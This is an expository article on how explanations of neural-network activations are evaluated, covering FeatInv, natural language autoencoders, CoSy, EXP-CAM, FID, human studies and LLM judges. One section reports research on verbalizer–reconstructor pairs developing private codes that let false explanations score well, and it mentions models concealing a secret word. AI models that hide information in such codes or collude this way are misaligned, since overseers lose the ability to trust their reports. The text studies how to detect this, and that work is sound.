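Only the part of the error along $w_A-w_B$ affects the lead of A over B. The top label therefore cannot change if the distance $\|\hat{h}-h\|$ is smaller than $g/\|w_A-w_B\|$ for every rival label B. In the example, the lead is 0.2 and the relevant direction is the first number, so any distance below 0.2 is safe. The first reconstruction moved by 0.3, which is over this limit. Staying within the limit is sufficient but not necessary, since the second reconstruction moved by 2 and kept the same label. The guarantee holds only when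 the final weighted sums are the only step after the activation.

Evaluators therefore also measure prediction agreement. With $y(x)$ for the label that the target network ranks first for input $x$, and $\hat{x}_i$ for the picture generated from the activation of $x_i$, it is

$$\text{agreement}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}\left[\,y(\hat{x}_i)=y(x_i)\,\right]$$

The bracket is 1 if the network gives both pictures the same top label and 0 otherwise. The original's label is the one the network assigned, whether or not it is correct, so a classifier that mistook a wolf for a husky should make the same mistake on the generated picture. A more lenient version counts a match if the original's top label is among the five highest-scoring labels for the generated picture.

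An NLA produces no new input, so an evaluator would have to replace the original activation in the language model with the reconstructed one and compare the predicted next tokens. This comparison can also miss errors, because two activations that lead to the same prediction can otherwise differ greatly.

### What FeatInv achieved

Neukirch and colleagues tested FeatInv on two convolutional networks, ResNet50 and the newer ConvNeXt, and on a transformer, SwinV2. They reported both cosine similarity and prediction agreement, using 10,000 generated pictures for each network. They resized each picture to the classifier's input size, ran it through the frozen classifier and computed the cosine between the original and new feature maps at every grid position, then reported the median over positions. For comparison, they trained a second version of FeatInv on the pooled features.

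| Network | Features supplied | Cosine | Same top label | Original top label in top five | FID |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | spatial | 0.40 | 63% | 87% | 12.32 |
| ConvNeXt | spatial | 0.61 | 76% | 94% | 7.14 |
| SwinV2 | spatial | 0.57 | 81% | 95% | 11.56 |
| ResNet50 | pooled | 0.09 | 22% | 47% | 26.37 |
| ConvNeXt | pooled | 0.18 | 18% | 42% | 31.01 |
| SwinV2 | pooled | 0.14 | 23% | 47% | 36.21 |

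With spatial features, ConvNeXt has the highest cosine and SwinV2 the highest agreement, so which network FeatInv explains best depends on the measure. Neukirch and colleagues call the classifier's output the "most reliable measure", because the classifier does not use all parts of the feature map equally. It is the right measure for claims about labels, but the cosine is more relevant to claims about what the layer represents. ResNet50's median cosine was 0.40, so half of its grid positions scored lower. If the object fills only a few of the 49 positions, the median may reveal little about how well the object's features were matched.

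The pooled rows show that a realistic picture need not match the activation. The pooled versions had FID realism scores between 26 and 36 (lower is better), which Neukirch and colleagues consider acceptable. Pictures that MiniSD made from class names alone scored about 29. Someone who judged only picture quality would have passed the pooled versions, although their feature maps had almost nothing in common with the originals.

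All three networks compute their label scores from the pooled features, so these features contain the information that determines the label. Low agreement in those rows therefore means that the generator failed to turn this information into an image that the classifier labels the same way. The low cosine is less of a failure, because a generator that was not given the locations of objects can't be expected to match the grid position by position.

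Other results also show that matching error depends on the generator as well as the network. When Neukirch and colleagues replaced the small encoder in front of the ControlNet with one that makes no assumptions about position, SwinV2's cosine fell from 0.57 to 0.37 and its agreement from 81% to 55%, although the classifier and its activations were unchanged. A poor match can therefore come from an unsuitable encoder, so it does not establish that the network discarded the missing detail.

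This complicates their explanation that ResNet50's weaker results come mainly from its feature space. A ResNet50 trained with a different recipe reached a cosine of 0.50 and 68% agreement, so what the network learned clearly matters. The same encoder may still suit some feature spaces better than others.

The FeatInv paper tests the method on blends of two photographs' feature maps. The generated images usually matched the target features worst when the two maps were mixed equally, which the paper takes as a sign that the average of two feature maps is not generally meaningful. But FeatInv was never trained on mixtures, so the error could be high either because the blended features are meaningless or because they are unfamiliar to the model.

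### Who computes the error

In FeatInv, the frozen target network computes the second activation, so anyone with the picture and the classifier can repeat the measurement. Training never minimised the matching error, so the scores above are a genuine test.

Other methods minimise it directly. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Unlocking Visual Secrets*, study an attack on privacy in which a phone runs the first layers of a network and sends the resulting activation to a server, where an attacker tries to recover the user's photograph. They search over the random input $v$ of a diffusion model $D$ for

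$$v^{*}=\arg\min_{v}\ \|F_1(D(v))-h\|^2+\lambda\,\text{TV}(D(v))$$

$F_1$ stands for the layers on the phone, and TV (total variation) penalises abrupt changes between neighbouring pixels. Before each step, the search rescales $v$ to resemble the random noise from which the diffusion model normally starts. The search reduces the matching error at every step, so a low final error shows mainly that the search worked.

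A low error does not mean that an attack has succeeded, because the attacker's aim is to recover the original photograph. Zhang and colleagues explain that deeper layers filter out more of the input and keep mostly what is needed for the task. More and more different pictures therefore share nearly the same activation as depth increases, and nearly all earlier attacks fail at late layers. Giving the diffusion model a written description of the scene improved the pictures, but any detail that came from the description did not come from the activation. A low error near the input implies that the pictures look alike, whereas the same error near the output may imply only that they contain the same kind of object.

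An NLA text is evaluated with the reconstructor, a second model trained together with the verbalizer, and never goes back through the target network in this way.

If the reconstructor improves while the texts stay the same, the FVE will rise even though the explanations are no better. False explanations can also score well if the two models develop private conventions that let the reconstructor infer correct activation values from false wording.

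*Train the Model, Not the Reader* looked for such conventions in small artificial worlds built from sentence templates, where the true content of every activation is known. After standard training, the study replaced the reconstructor with an independent one that had not been trained on the pair's texts. The corrected cosine fell by 0.17 to 0.38. A weaker replacement could also cause such a fall, so the study flipped claims one at a time to test which ones each reconstructor relied on. For the slots that carried a private code, reliance dropped from 53–89% of claims to 8–23% after the swap. The independent reconstructor still relied on true claims, which it would not have done if it were merely weaker.

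The evidence from larger NLAs is more reassuring. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues paraphrased the texts, shuffled their snippets or translated them into French, the FVE fell only slightly, and this drop did not grow during training. When Denamganaï had an uninvolved model rewrite the texts of a released NLA, the resulting loss was only 2.1% of the distance to another activation's text. These results are evidence against codes hidden in exact wording or word order. But a false statement that survives paraphrase could still serve as a code, so an independent reconstructor remains the stricter check.

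### How FVE and known answers changed during NLA training

After the warm start, the NLAs of Fraser-Taliente and colleagues typically had an FVE of about 0.3 to 0.4. Those they evaluated reached 0.6 to 0.8 by the end of training. The FVE grew roughly with the logarithm of the number of training steps, so each doubling of the steps added about the same amount. For Gemma-3-27B, raising the FVE from 0.38 to 0.71 took a day and a half on 16 high-end graphics processors.

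*Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (Bazzani and Mossing, 2026) uses five tests to find out whether the texts also became more informative. In each test, the researchers knew something that the activation ought to contain. In one, the target model reads a transcript of about 30 multiple-choice questions, each with a black square beside one option. The square always marks the correct option in some transcripts and always marks a wrong one in others. The test measures whether the text from the natural language autoencoder (NLA) correctly reports which.

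NLAs trained on three Claude models scored better on all five tests as their FVE rose. Some of the gains were small. On the Classification test, the NLA for Claude Opus 4.6 scored 83% before reinforcement learning and 86% after it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues suggest that the missing information may be absent from the activation, that the test may be noisy, or that some information is hard to put into words.

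FVE was a poor guide for comparing models. The NLA for Opus 4.6 had a lower FVE than the other two throughout training, yet did best on four of the five tests. The target models differ too much for a firm conclusion, but the result rules out using FVE alone to choose between NLAs for different models. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues expect that a language model given the full input would do well on all five tests. They use the tests to track progress within a training run and do not claim that the answers require an NLA.

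Bazzani and Mossing designed some tests to meet that objection. They asked the open model Qwen3-8B to identify the age group of a blog's author, the period of a book and the native language of an essay's writer. For almost every phrasing of the question, it answered more accurately from NLA texts than from the document itself. This meets the standard of outperforming a reader of the input, at least when the reader is the same model, but Claude Opus 4.8 did much better from the documents alone.

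They then followed eight tests through 12 training runs, made up of four training recipes with three random starts each. Every test improved sharply over the first 100 rounds of reinforcement learning. Over the next 400 they went different ways:

- Scores kept rising for most of training when the NLA had to reveal a secret word that a model had learned to conceal, or a concept that the researchers had injected into the activations.
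- Scores stayed flat for the age of blog authors, and for whether a misleading hint had caused a wrong answer.
- Scores fell for the period of a book and for naming the method behind a mental calculation, even though reconstruction kept improving.

The falling scores are the important ones for anyone who relies on FVE. Bazzani and Mossing suggest that a word like "Victorian" or the name of an algebraic method takes up space in a short text but helps little with the reconstruction. Further training may replace it with details that improve the reconstruction but tell an auditor less. In the extreme case, an NLA could copy the passage the model had just read and reconstruct the activation well without explaining anything.

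The calculation test is weaker evidence than the period test, because its grader accepts any method that is plausible for the problem, whether or not the model used it. But the period test, which has a definite answer, shows the same decline. An evaluator choosing among saved versions of an NLA should therefore run tests like these on each version, since the one with the highest FVE may not be the most informative.

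### Testing a neuron's label with generated pictures

Some methods describe what a single neuron responds to in general, with a label such as "submarine". There is no particular activation to reconstruct, and an image classifier cannot read the label. Kopf, Bommer and colleagues (2024), in *CoSy*, get round this by turning the label into pictures:

1. A text-to-image model generates a set of pictures from the label.
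2. The frozen classifier processes these pictures and a control set of ordinary photographs, and the evaluator records the neuron's response to each.
3. A score compares the two sets of responses.

They use two scores. With $A_0$ for the $n$ control responses $a$, and $A_1$ for the $m$ responses $b$ to generated pictures,

$$\text{AUC}=\frac{1}{n\,m}\sum_{a\in A_0}\sum_{b\in A_1}\mathbf{1}[a<b],\qquad \text{MAD}=\frac{\bar{b}-\bar{a}}{s_0}$$

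AUC is the share of pairs, each with one generated picture and one control, in which the generated picture gets the stronger response, so chance would give 0.5. MAD is the difference between the average responses to the generated pictures and the controls, divided by $s_0$, the standard deviation of the control responses. If the control responses are 1, 2 and 3 and the generated pictures get 2.5 and 4, the generated picture gets the stronger response in five of the six pairs, so the AUC is 0.83. The MAD is 1.25.

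To check the scores, Kopf and colleagues used output neurons, whose correct labels are known because each represents one class. Across four classifiers, true labels had an average AUC of 0.98 to 0.99, and random labels had 0.44 to 0.49. This also addresses the concern that neurons might respond to artifacts in generated images, because random labels would then have scored above chance too.

Kopf and colleagues next compared three labelling methods on neurons just before the output in six networks. INVERT and CLIP-Dissect had average AUCs between 0.73 and 0.96, while MILAN's ranged from 0.44 to 0.65. INVERT chooses its labels by maximising an AUC, which they warn may favour it. On MAD, CLIP-Dissect did better than INVERT in the convolutional networks. MILAN often produces labels such as "white areas" or "nothing", which are hard for an image generator to draw, so even a correct label can get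 a low score.

CoSy can give a high score to a label that is too narrow, because it tests only whether the neuron responds strongly to the labelled concept. The label "beagle" would score highly for a neuron that responds to every breed of dog, because the neuron responds more to beagles than to most control photographs. To catch this error, an evaluator would have to check which control photographs also produce strong responses.

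### Masks that preserve activations

For a mask $m$ on a photograph $x$, the target network computes the error, and training minimises that error directly. Suhail, Anand and Sethi (2025), in *EXP-CAM*, write the matching term as

$$L_{\text{act}}=\sum_{\ell}\alpha_\ell\, d\big(\phi_\ell(x),\phi_\ell(m\odot x)\big)$$

where $\phi_\ell$ is the activation at layer $\ell$, $\alpha_\ell$ is the weight of that layer and $d$ is a distance such as the mean squared error. This term has a trivial solution. A mask of all ones keeps the whole photograph, so the two activations are identical and the error is exactly 0. Such a mask matches perfectly and explains nothing.

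The full objective is a weighted sum of this term and six others:

- A cross-entropy term rewards a high probability for the original label. Suhail and colleagues include it to exclude masks that match the activations but flip the class, as in the example with the small distance.
- Another term penalises differences between the complete lists of label probabilities.
- The area penalty $\|m\|_1$ adds up the mask's values and so counts the pixels it keeps.
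- The penalty $\|m-m^2\|_1$ is 0 for values of 0 and 1 and largest at 0.5, which pushes the mask towards clear choices.
- A total variation penalty counts the edges between kept and removed pixels. A solid square of 10 by 10 pixels has 40 such edges, and the same 100 pixels scattered singly have 400.
- A robustness term fills the hidden region with random noise and again rewards the original label.

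The whole photograph also scores 0 on the probability, clear-choice and edge terms, so only the area penalty directly discourages a mask that keeps everything. When Suhail and colleagues trained with the matching losses alone, the mask grew to nearly the entire image.

A small mask is a compromise between matching and size, so its matching error means little without the share of pixels it keeps. The compromise also differs between pictures. In the examples that Suhail and colleagues compare with Grad-CAM, the weight on area ranges from 5.3 for a jackfruit to 80 for a window shade, and the other weights and the classifier also vary. Readers therefore can't tell from the sizes of two such masks which decision rested on less evidence.

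The same examples show why agreement on the label can overstate a match. The classifier gave "window shade" a probability of 0.22 for the original photograph and 0.78 for the masked one. For a picture of green apples, the top label's probability rose from 0.10 to 0.62. Masking did not change the top label in either case, so both count as full agreement. But a masked picture that reproduced the network's behaviour would have kept the probability close to its original value.

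## Inspecting the samples

A matching error measures the size of a difference but not its kind. Suppose two FeatInv pictures of a Labrador on a lawn have the same cosine similarity to the original feature map, but one shows a correct dog on a carpet and the other shows a five-legged dog on a correct lawn. Anyone looking at the pictures can see these errors at a glance, but nobody could identify them from the cosine similarity.

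Inspecting samples also reveals faults that nobody thought to measure. If forty pictures generated from forty unrelated photographs all have the same soft evening light, the light probably comes from the generator prior, and an evaluator who only computed distances would not notice it. Inspection catches even more of what distances miss when the samples are texts, because changing one claim in an NLA text barely changes the reconstruction, but a reader who knows the passage may spot the wrong claim at once.

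But people can also find a theme in almost any set of pictures, even when none is there, and a sharp picture easily looks more trustworthy than a blurred one, whatever the activation contained. Inspecting samples is therefore a good way to form a hypothesis, but to confirm it, the evaluator has to set up the inspection so that it could prove the hypothesis wrong.

### From looking to measuring

An evaluator could test the claim that FeatInv's pictures show what ResNet50 has retained of a particular photograph. The evaluator would draw 100 photographs of dogs at random from a set not used in training, and generate five pictures from each photograph's activation. A rater would then see the five pictures next to two photographs of the same breed, and pick the one that supplied the activation. A rater who guesses would be right half the time.

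Choosing the pictures at random prevents anyone from hand-picking successes, and showing five lets the rater look for what they share, such as a dog lying down and facing left. The two photographs show the same breed because otherwise the rater could answer from the breed alone, which a class name would also provide. If the test also includes pictures from a rival method, neither the rater nor anyone who talks to the rater should know which method made which set. The test needs many photographs as well as many raters, since twenty people judging the same five dogs provide evidence only about those five dogs.

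The question also has a right answer. Asking people how convincing the pictures look would mostly measure how well the diffusion model generates images, but such questions are common. *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans* (Suh, Hurley and colleagues, 2025) reviews published studies in which people evaluated explanations. In many of these studies, researchers asked participants little more than "Do you think this is explainable – yes or no?" In others, they had participants compare the new method with a plainly worse explanation, such as one with grammatical errors.

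### Two experiments with feature visualisations

Researchers have tested the synthetic images produced by activation maximisation using tasks with correct answers. The two main experiments are several years old and cover one visualisation method and one network, but their designs are still worth copying.

Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020), in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, tested whether such images help people predict what a classifier responds to. They used InceptionV1, a Google image classifier from 2014, and made the images with the method of *Feature Visualization*. In each trial they picked one channel, one of the numbers that a layer computes at every grid position, and averaged it over the grid. The participant saw reference images that drive this average very high and others that drive it very low, and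 had to choose which of two ordinary photographs also drives it high. Doshi-Velez and Kim introduced this kind of task in 2017 as forward simulation, in which a person gets an input and an explanation and guesses what the model will compute.

Participants chose correctly in 82% of trials with synthetic reference images and in 92% with real photographs that strongly activate the channel, which Borowski and colleagues included as a simple baseline. Without any references, participants were close to chance. On trials they got right, they were also about 3.7 seconds faster with photographs than with synthetic images, and more often certain of their answer.

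Only ten people took part in this experiment, but a second one with 23 found the same pattern. Experts did no better than lay people. Participants scored slightly higher on channels that looked especially interpretable than on random ones, though the difference was not significant. The number of reference images mattered more. With only one, scores fell to 65% for synthetic images and 73% for photographs, which is a good reason to show several samples. Participants varied greatly in how intuitive they found the synthetic images, so their opinions would have been a poor substitute for the task.

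Borowski and colleagues made the task as easy as possible to get an upper bound on how much the images help. They took both photographs in each pair from the extremes, so the scores do not show whether people could predict middling responses. The comparison may also favour photographs, because it is easier to match one photograph to another than to a synthetic pattern. Defenders of synthetic images argue that optimisation can isolate what causes a channel to respond. Photographs cannot show whether a channel responds to dogs' eyes or dogs' faces, for example, because the two nearly always appear together.

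Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues tested that claim in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* (2021). They took a photograph that strongly activates a channel and made two copies, each with a plain square of 90 by 90 pixels covering a different part. They placed one square where it reduced the channel's response most and the other where it left the response highest. Participants looked at nine reference images and had to choose the copy that activates the channel more. If a synthetic image isolates the eye from the face, it should help them see which square reduced the response more.

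The researchers ran five conditions with 50 crowdworkers in each, and every worker saw only one kind of reference. Before collecting data, they set five criteria for excluding careless participants, including a minimum score on deliberately obvious trials. Two of the researchers also completed every trial to estimate the best a person could do.

| Reference images | Crowdworkers | Two experts |
|---|---|---|
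| Synthetic | 67% | 69% |
| Strongly activating photographs | 67% | 73% |
| Synthetic images and photographs together | 67% | 68% |
| Photographs blurred except for one patch | 66% | 70% |
| None | 60% | 62% |

The abstract gives 68% for the synthetic images. Among the crowdworkers, only the condition without references differed significantly from the others. How easily a gap like 68% versus 60% could arise by chance depends on the number of people and pictures.

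People who had seen nothing about the channel scored 60%, which is better than chance, probably because a square over a dog's head tends to do more damage than a square over the sky. Always choosing the copy with the main object visible scored 63%, as did always choosing the copy whose square covers the less varied patch. An evaluator who ran only the synthetic condition and compared its 67% with 50% would have missed these baselines and reported a clear success.

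Zimmermann and colleagues also checked whether participants agreed with one another. They used Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when agreement is at chance level and 1 when it is perfect. Kappa averaged 0.14 for pairs of participants who had seen synthetic images and 0.33 for pairs who had seen photographs. So the synthetic images did not lead people to a shared idea of what the channel responds to.

The test puts synthetic images at a disadvantage because its square has a fixed size. The square cannot cover just an eye, so the test may not show the benefit of an image that correctly singles out the eye. In the same study, Zimmermann and colleagues also repeated the earlier comparison by Borowski and colleagues, using crowdworkers and some of the original channels. Photographs again did better than synthetic images, but much the same team ran both studies.

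Neither result transfers directly to FeatInv or NLAs, which explain a single activation rather than a channel in general, but the same baseline can be used. For FeatInv, it would be real photographs whose feature maps are closest to the target. If raters learn just as much from those photographs, the diffusion model isn't worth the extra computation.

### FID and measures of variety

Researchers often use automatic scores to sort through candidate sets before any test with people. The usual one for pictures is FID, the Fréchet Inception distance. A program runs a set of real pictures and a set of generated ones through a fixed Inception classifier and records 2,048 numbers for each picture. It summarises each set by its mean $\mu$ and its covariance $\Sigma$, a table of how the numbers vary and vary together, and computes

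$$\text{FID}=\|\mu_r-\mu_g\|^2+\operatorname{Tr}\!\left(\Sigma_r+\Sigma_g-2(\Sigma_r\Sigma_g)^{1/2}\right)$$

where $r$ stands for real, $g$ for generated, and Tr adds up the diagonal entries of the table. The score is 0 if the two sets have the same mean and covariance.

With a single number per example, the formula shrinks to

$$D=(\mu_r-\mu_g)^2+(s_r-s_g)^2$$

where $s$ is the standard deviation. Suppose real examples have a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of 2. A generated set with a mean of 12 and the same spread scores 4. A set of identical examples, all at exactly 10, has no spread and also scores 4. The first set is varied but too strong, and the second is the same example over and over.

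FID treats the image features in each set as normally distributed, so a set with two tight clusters can get a perfect score against a set with none. The features come from a classifier trained on ImageNet photographs, so FID misses differences those features don't capture, and its scores for drawings or X-rays are doubtful. It also needs thousands of images, because estimates from small samples come out too high.

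For explanations, FID's most serious assumption is that only the sets of images matter, regardless of which picture explains which photograph. Shuffling FeatInv's 10,000 pictures so that each is paired with a different photograph would leave the FID exactly the same but make nearly every explanation wrong. FeatInv's pooled versions come close to this in practice, with an acceptable FID but almost no match to the activations.

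Mishra and colleagues adapted FID to choose among their 27 settings for the singing detector without inspecting every result. They replaced the Inception features with one number per example, the detector's response. For each setting, they generated 50 examples and compared the responses with those for the 50 real excerpts that activated the detector most. A setting does well if its responses are about as strong and as varied as those for the real excerpts. This rules out settings that barely raise the response and those that push it to unrealistic extremes, such as the worst setting, where responses went as high as 78.

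The metric does not measure whether an excerpt sounds like music. Noise that produced the right responses would get a perfect score, although the trained generator makes such noise unlikely. Mishra and colleagues support the ranking with spectrograms, which plot sound energy over time and pitch, for two starting points under the best, median and worst settings. They left listening tests to later work, so they checked a metric meant to replace inspection by inspecting a few samples themselves.

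FID also takes variety into account only across the whole set, whereas an evaluator needs to know how much the samples for one activation differ. With $K$ samples $\hat{x}_1,\dots,\hat{x}_K$ for an activation, a simple measure is the average distance over all pairs:

$$V=\frac{2}{K(K-1)}\sum_{i<j}d(\hat{x}_i,\hat{x}_j)$$

The interpretation of $V$ depends on the distance $d$. If $d$ compares the target network's activations, $V$ should be small, because all the samples are supposed to match the same activation. If $d$ compares pixels, or features from an unrelated network, $V$ measures how much the generator varies what the activation doesn't determine.

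In that second case, a high value is not a merit in itself. Most of the variety in Mishra and colleagues' best examples came from the random numbers used to start them. A low value is also ambiguous, because the activation may determine nearly everything about the picture, or the generator may produce nearly the same picture whatever activation it receives. The evaluator can tell these apart by comparing $V$ with the average distance between samples for different activations, which is also low if the generator ignores its input.

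For NLA texts, counting is simpler. A claim that appears in nine of ten texts for one activation, and in hardly any texts for other activations, deserves more attention than a claim that appears once.

### Language models as judges

Reading ten thousand NLA texts is tedious, so evaluators usually have a language model grade them. One approach still grades against a right answer. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (2025) describes 2023 work by Bills and colleagues, who had a language model read the explanation of a neuron and predict the neuron's responses. The score is the correlation between the predicted and actual responses. This is forward simulation with a language model in place of a person.

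A low score on such a test may mean that the explanation is poor, that the judge misread a good one, or that the thing being explained is too messy for any single sentence to describe. *Evaluating SAE Interpretability Without Explanations* (Paulo and Belrose, 2026) raises this problem for sparse autoencoders, which split a model's activations into many separate features. Researchers use these scores to decide how interpretable the features are, but the scores depend just as much on the models that write and grade the explanations.

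The other approach is to have the language model grade each explanation directly, and people then have to check the grades. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues did this for their NLA texts. Two of them graded 186 explanations by hand and agreed with the automatic grader 97% of the time.

The meaning of such an agreement figure depends on how the grades are distributed. Suppose each grade is a yes or no on whether a text mentions being tested. If half of the texts get a yes, 97% agreement corresponds to a kappa of 0.94. If only 2% do, two graders who each answered yes at random 2% of the time would agree on 96% of the texts, and 97% agreement corresponds to a kappa of only 0.23. An evaluator can avoid this problem by having people grade equal numbers of texts that the automatic grader accepted and rejected. The human graders should work separately and without seeing the automatic grades, so that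 their agreement with each other indicates how well any grader could be expected to do. At least one of them should have had no part in building the method.

Even perfect agreement between the grader and human readers would show only that the grader reads the texts as people do. If a text says the model suspects it is being tested, both will find that statement, but it may still be a confabulation, a claim that reads well but is false.

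### Looking beyond the strongest responses

According to *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, perhaps the most common way to test a neuron's label with human raters is to show them the inputs that activate the neuron most and ask whether the label fits. This measures only recall, the share of strongly activating inputs that contain the labelled concept. "Animal" has perfect recall for a neuron that responds only to beagles, since every beagle is an animal. Raters don't see the cats and horses that leave the neuron inactive, so the test doesn't reveal that the label is too broad. CoSy has the opposite flaw of accepting labels that are too narrow.

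The same error can occur with generated samples. If raters see only one photograph and its FeatInv pictures, they may confirm that the two fit even when the pictures show no more than "a dog on grass", which would fit many other photographs. The matching task for the dogs therefore includes a second photograph.

Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Top Activations*, had crowdworkers judge labels on inputs of all kinds. Each worker sees a label and 15 images and marks the images that show the concept. The score is the correlation between these marks and the neuron's responses over a whole dataset. It is 1 if the response rises and falls exactly with the concept and 0 if the two are unrelated. The label "animal" would score poorly for the beagle neuron, because most animals don't activate it.

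Cost is the obvious difficulty. In the 2025 version of the study, *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations*, the researchers put the price of marking every image for a single label at about $600, with three workers per image. A small random sample is cheap but may not contain the concept at all, since most concepts are rare. They therefore draw images unevenly. They favour images that strongly activate the neuron and that probably contain the concept according to SigLIP, an existing model that scores how well a text fits an image. A weight then corrects for the uneven draw:

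$$\hat{\rho}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}w_i\,a_i\,c_i,\qquad w_i=\frac{p_i}{q_i}$$

Here $n$ is the number of images drawn. For image $i$, $a_i$ is the neuron's response and $c_i$ is the workers' verdict, both rescaled to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The weight $w_i$ is $p_i$, the chance of picking the image in an even draw, divided by $q_i$, its chance in the actual draw. An image 50 times as likely to be picked as in an even draw therefore counts a fiftieth as much. In their tests, this method needed about a thirtieth as many images as even sampling for a similar error.

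The other difficulty is that raters make mistakes. On images with known labels, individual crowdworkers were wrong 13% of the time. If a concept appears in one image out of 1,000, a worker who went through them all would mark about 130 images wrongly and at most one rightly. The researchers therefore calculate how likely the concept is to be present, given the ratings. If $\alpha$ of $m$ workers mark it as present, each worker errs with probability $\eta$, and the concept has a prior probability of $\beta$, Bayes' rule gives

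$$P(\text{present})=\frac{\beta(1-\eta)^{\alpha}\eta^{m-\alpha}}{\beta(1-\eta)^{\alpha}\eta^{m-\alpha}+(1-\beta)\,\eta^{\alpha}(1-\eta)^{m-\alpha}}$$

With an error rate of 0.13 and a prior of 0.01, the probability that the concept is present is only 6% if two out of three ratings are positive, and 75% if all three are. A majority vote would count it as present in both cases. The calculation reduced the number of ratings needed by another factor of about five. Together, the two techniques cut the estimated cost of the full study from $108,000 to $720.

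Oikarinen and colleagues report average correlations of only about 0.2 at best. Recent methods that use a large language model to write the description did no better than simpler ones, partly because they focus on the strongest responses, which makes their descriptions too specific. The best method, Linear Explanations, can describe a neuron as a weighted mixture of concepts, such as three parts dog and two parts cat.

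One version of the score takes its prior from SigLIP's predictions, so the evaluation mixes human judgement with a model's output. This version might favour Linear Explanations, which can learn from SigLIP's labels. The method still came first when a simple majority vote replaced the calculation, but by a smaller margin.

### The neuron that responds to cats and cars

The results of an inspection also depend on who is looking. The best example is neuron 4e:55 in InceptionV1, the same network that Borowski and Zimmermann used. According to Head Topics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions*, a 2020 paper co-written by the researcher Nick Cammarata presented it as a textbook example of a polysemantic neuron, one that responds to unrelated things. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let's Try To Understand AI Monosemanticity* quotes a description of the neuron as responding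 to cats' faces, the fronts of cars and cats' legs. The neuron helped convince many researchers that networks pack concepts together in ways people cannot untangle.

In October 2026 Cammarata, by then at the company Goodfire, retracted that reading in an essay, *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*. Zvi quotes his account in *I Can See Everything*. Cammarata opened a grid of images that he had seen hundreds of times before and, for once, spent a few seconds wondering what they had in common. He decided that it was a V shape, since a cat's face and the front of a car seen at an angle are both pointed. He was looking at the same trained network as in 2020 and had changed only the question he asked about it.

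The new description, unlike "cats and cars", implies that the neuron should respond to other pointed things and ignore round ones. According to Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all*, it responds to foxes' faces and pool tables, but not to a snail's shell or a dobermann's face. These examples are stronger evidence if someone picked them before checking the neuron's response. Most people would call a dobermann's head fairly pointed, so whether that example supports the label depends on who decides what counts as a V.

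IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'* reports that Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, thinks the essay defines a neuron with a single meaning too loosely, and that several of its examples still look polysemantic to him. Hindustan Times reports that he also worries that understanding some of a neuron's behaviour will not guarantee a complete picture.

The objection is strong because almost any collection of objects fits some description if the description can be broad enough. A loose definition also makes progress hard to measure. In 2023 Cammarata could interpret 1.7% of the neurons in GPT-2 XL, an early language model. He now estimates that about 70% of a random sample of 500 have one main meaning. Better tools must account for some of that rise, but so could a looser idea of what counts as one meaning.

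Cammarata still has a point when he writes that polysemanticity "is often more a claim about the observer than the neuron". One of his examples is a neuron in a language model that mostly responded to "pr", but also to some Bengali and to web addresses in Base64, a code that turns data into strings of letters and digits. The mixture looked arbitrary until he decoded the addresses and found words containing "pr". An inspector who could not decode Base64 would have reported the neuron as polysemantic in good faith.

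According to Head Topics, a 30 October revision of the essay clarifies that the neuron still detects cats and cars, and that the V shape is the feature they share. Both descriptions may therefore be partly right, but it is unclear how much of the neuron's behaviour each one covers. The method of Oikarinen and colleagues could measure this. Raters unaware of the dispute would mark V shapes, and others would mark cats and cars, on images spanning the full range of the neuron's responses. The better description is the one whose marks correlate more strongly with those responses.

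### How often researchers test explanations on people

Suh and colleagues tried to count how many papers on explainable AI test their explanations on people. They searched Scopus, a database of academic publications, and found 18,254 papers on explainable AI. In 253 of them, the title or abstract contained a phrase that suggested human evaluation, such as "human feedback" or "user interview". Three people scored each of the 253. They set aside 16 as off topic and found that 109 had not tested their explanations on anyone. The remaining 128 papers, or 0.7% of the original total, had done so. A news report by MIT Lincoln Laboratory, where the study was done, gives the number as 126, which rounds to the same percentage.

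The true share is almost certainly higher. Suh and colleagues read only the papers that contained one of their phrases, so a study that described its experiments in other words counted as having none. For instance, Borowski and colleagues' abstract contains "human participants" and "psychophysical paradigm" but none of the listed phrases. Another review, *Position: Explainable AI Cannot Advance Without Better User Studies*, analysed 607 papers on explainable AI with user studies, nearly five times as many as Suh and colleagues found. Suh and colleagues also cite an earlier survey of 300 papers from leading conferences, in which one in five evaluated explanations with users. They point out that even if the true number were ten times their count, only 7% of papers would have tested their methods on people. Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026) note that few studies have had people directly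 compare single neurons with the features that newer methods, such as sparse autoencoders, extract.

Many of the existing tests are weak. Of the 128 papers, 13 did not state how many people took part. Some relied on two or three experts, and many recruited students although the intended users were pilots or doctors. Most of the 607 user studies did not compare explanations with a baseline or with placebos, which look like real explanations but carry no information. Without a placebo, an evaluator cannot tell whether people did better because of what the explanation contained or only because they had something to look at.

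## When the error score and the inspection disagree

The matching error and the inspection of samples can disagree. A picture may match the target activation almost exactly and still look like static. A fluent NLA text may allow a good reconstruction even though nearly every sentence in it is false. The error and the inspection support different claims, so averaging them into one grade would hide such cases.

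### The four combinations

In this table, an error is low if it meets the evaluator's pass mark. Samples are convincing if people can tell what the samples show and find nothing wrong when checking them against the input.

| | Convincing samples | Unconvincing samples |
|---|---|---|
| **Low error** | The explanation reproduces the activation and people can read it. Claims about what caused the decision still need an intervention. | An unrecognisable picture shows that the network represents two inputs alike although people see them as different. A false text identifies the activation to its reconstructor, but none of its claims gains support from the low error. |
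| **High error** | The generator makes good pictures or prose. The samples are not evidence about this activation. | The method has failed at this layer. The activation may still contain the information. |

For pictures, a high error is always a failure of the method, because the original photograph has an error of 0. For example, FeatInv's pooled versions made pictures that looked realistic but had a high error, because they hardly matched the feature maps. For texts, a high error is more ambiguous, because a few sentences may be too short to specify the activation.

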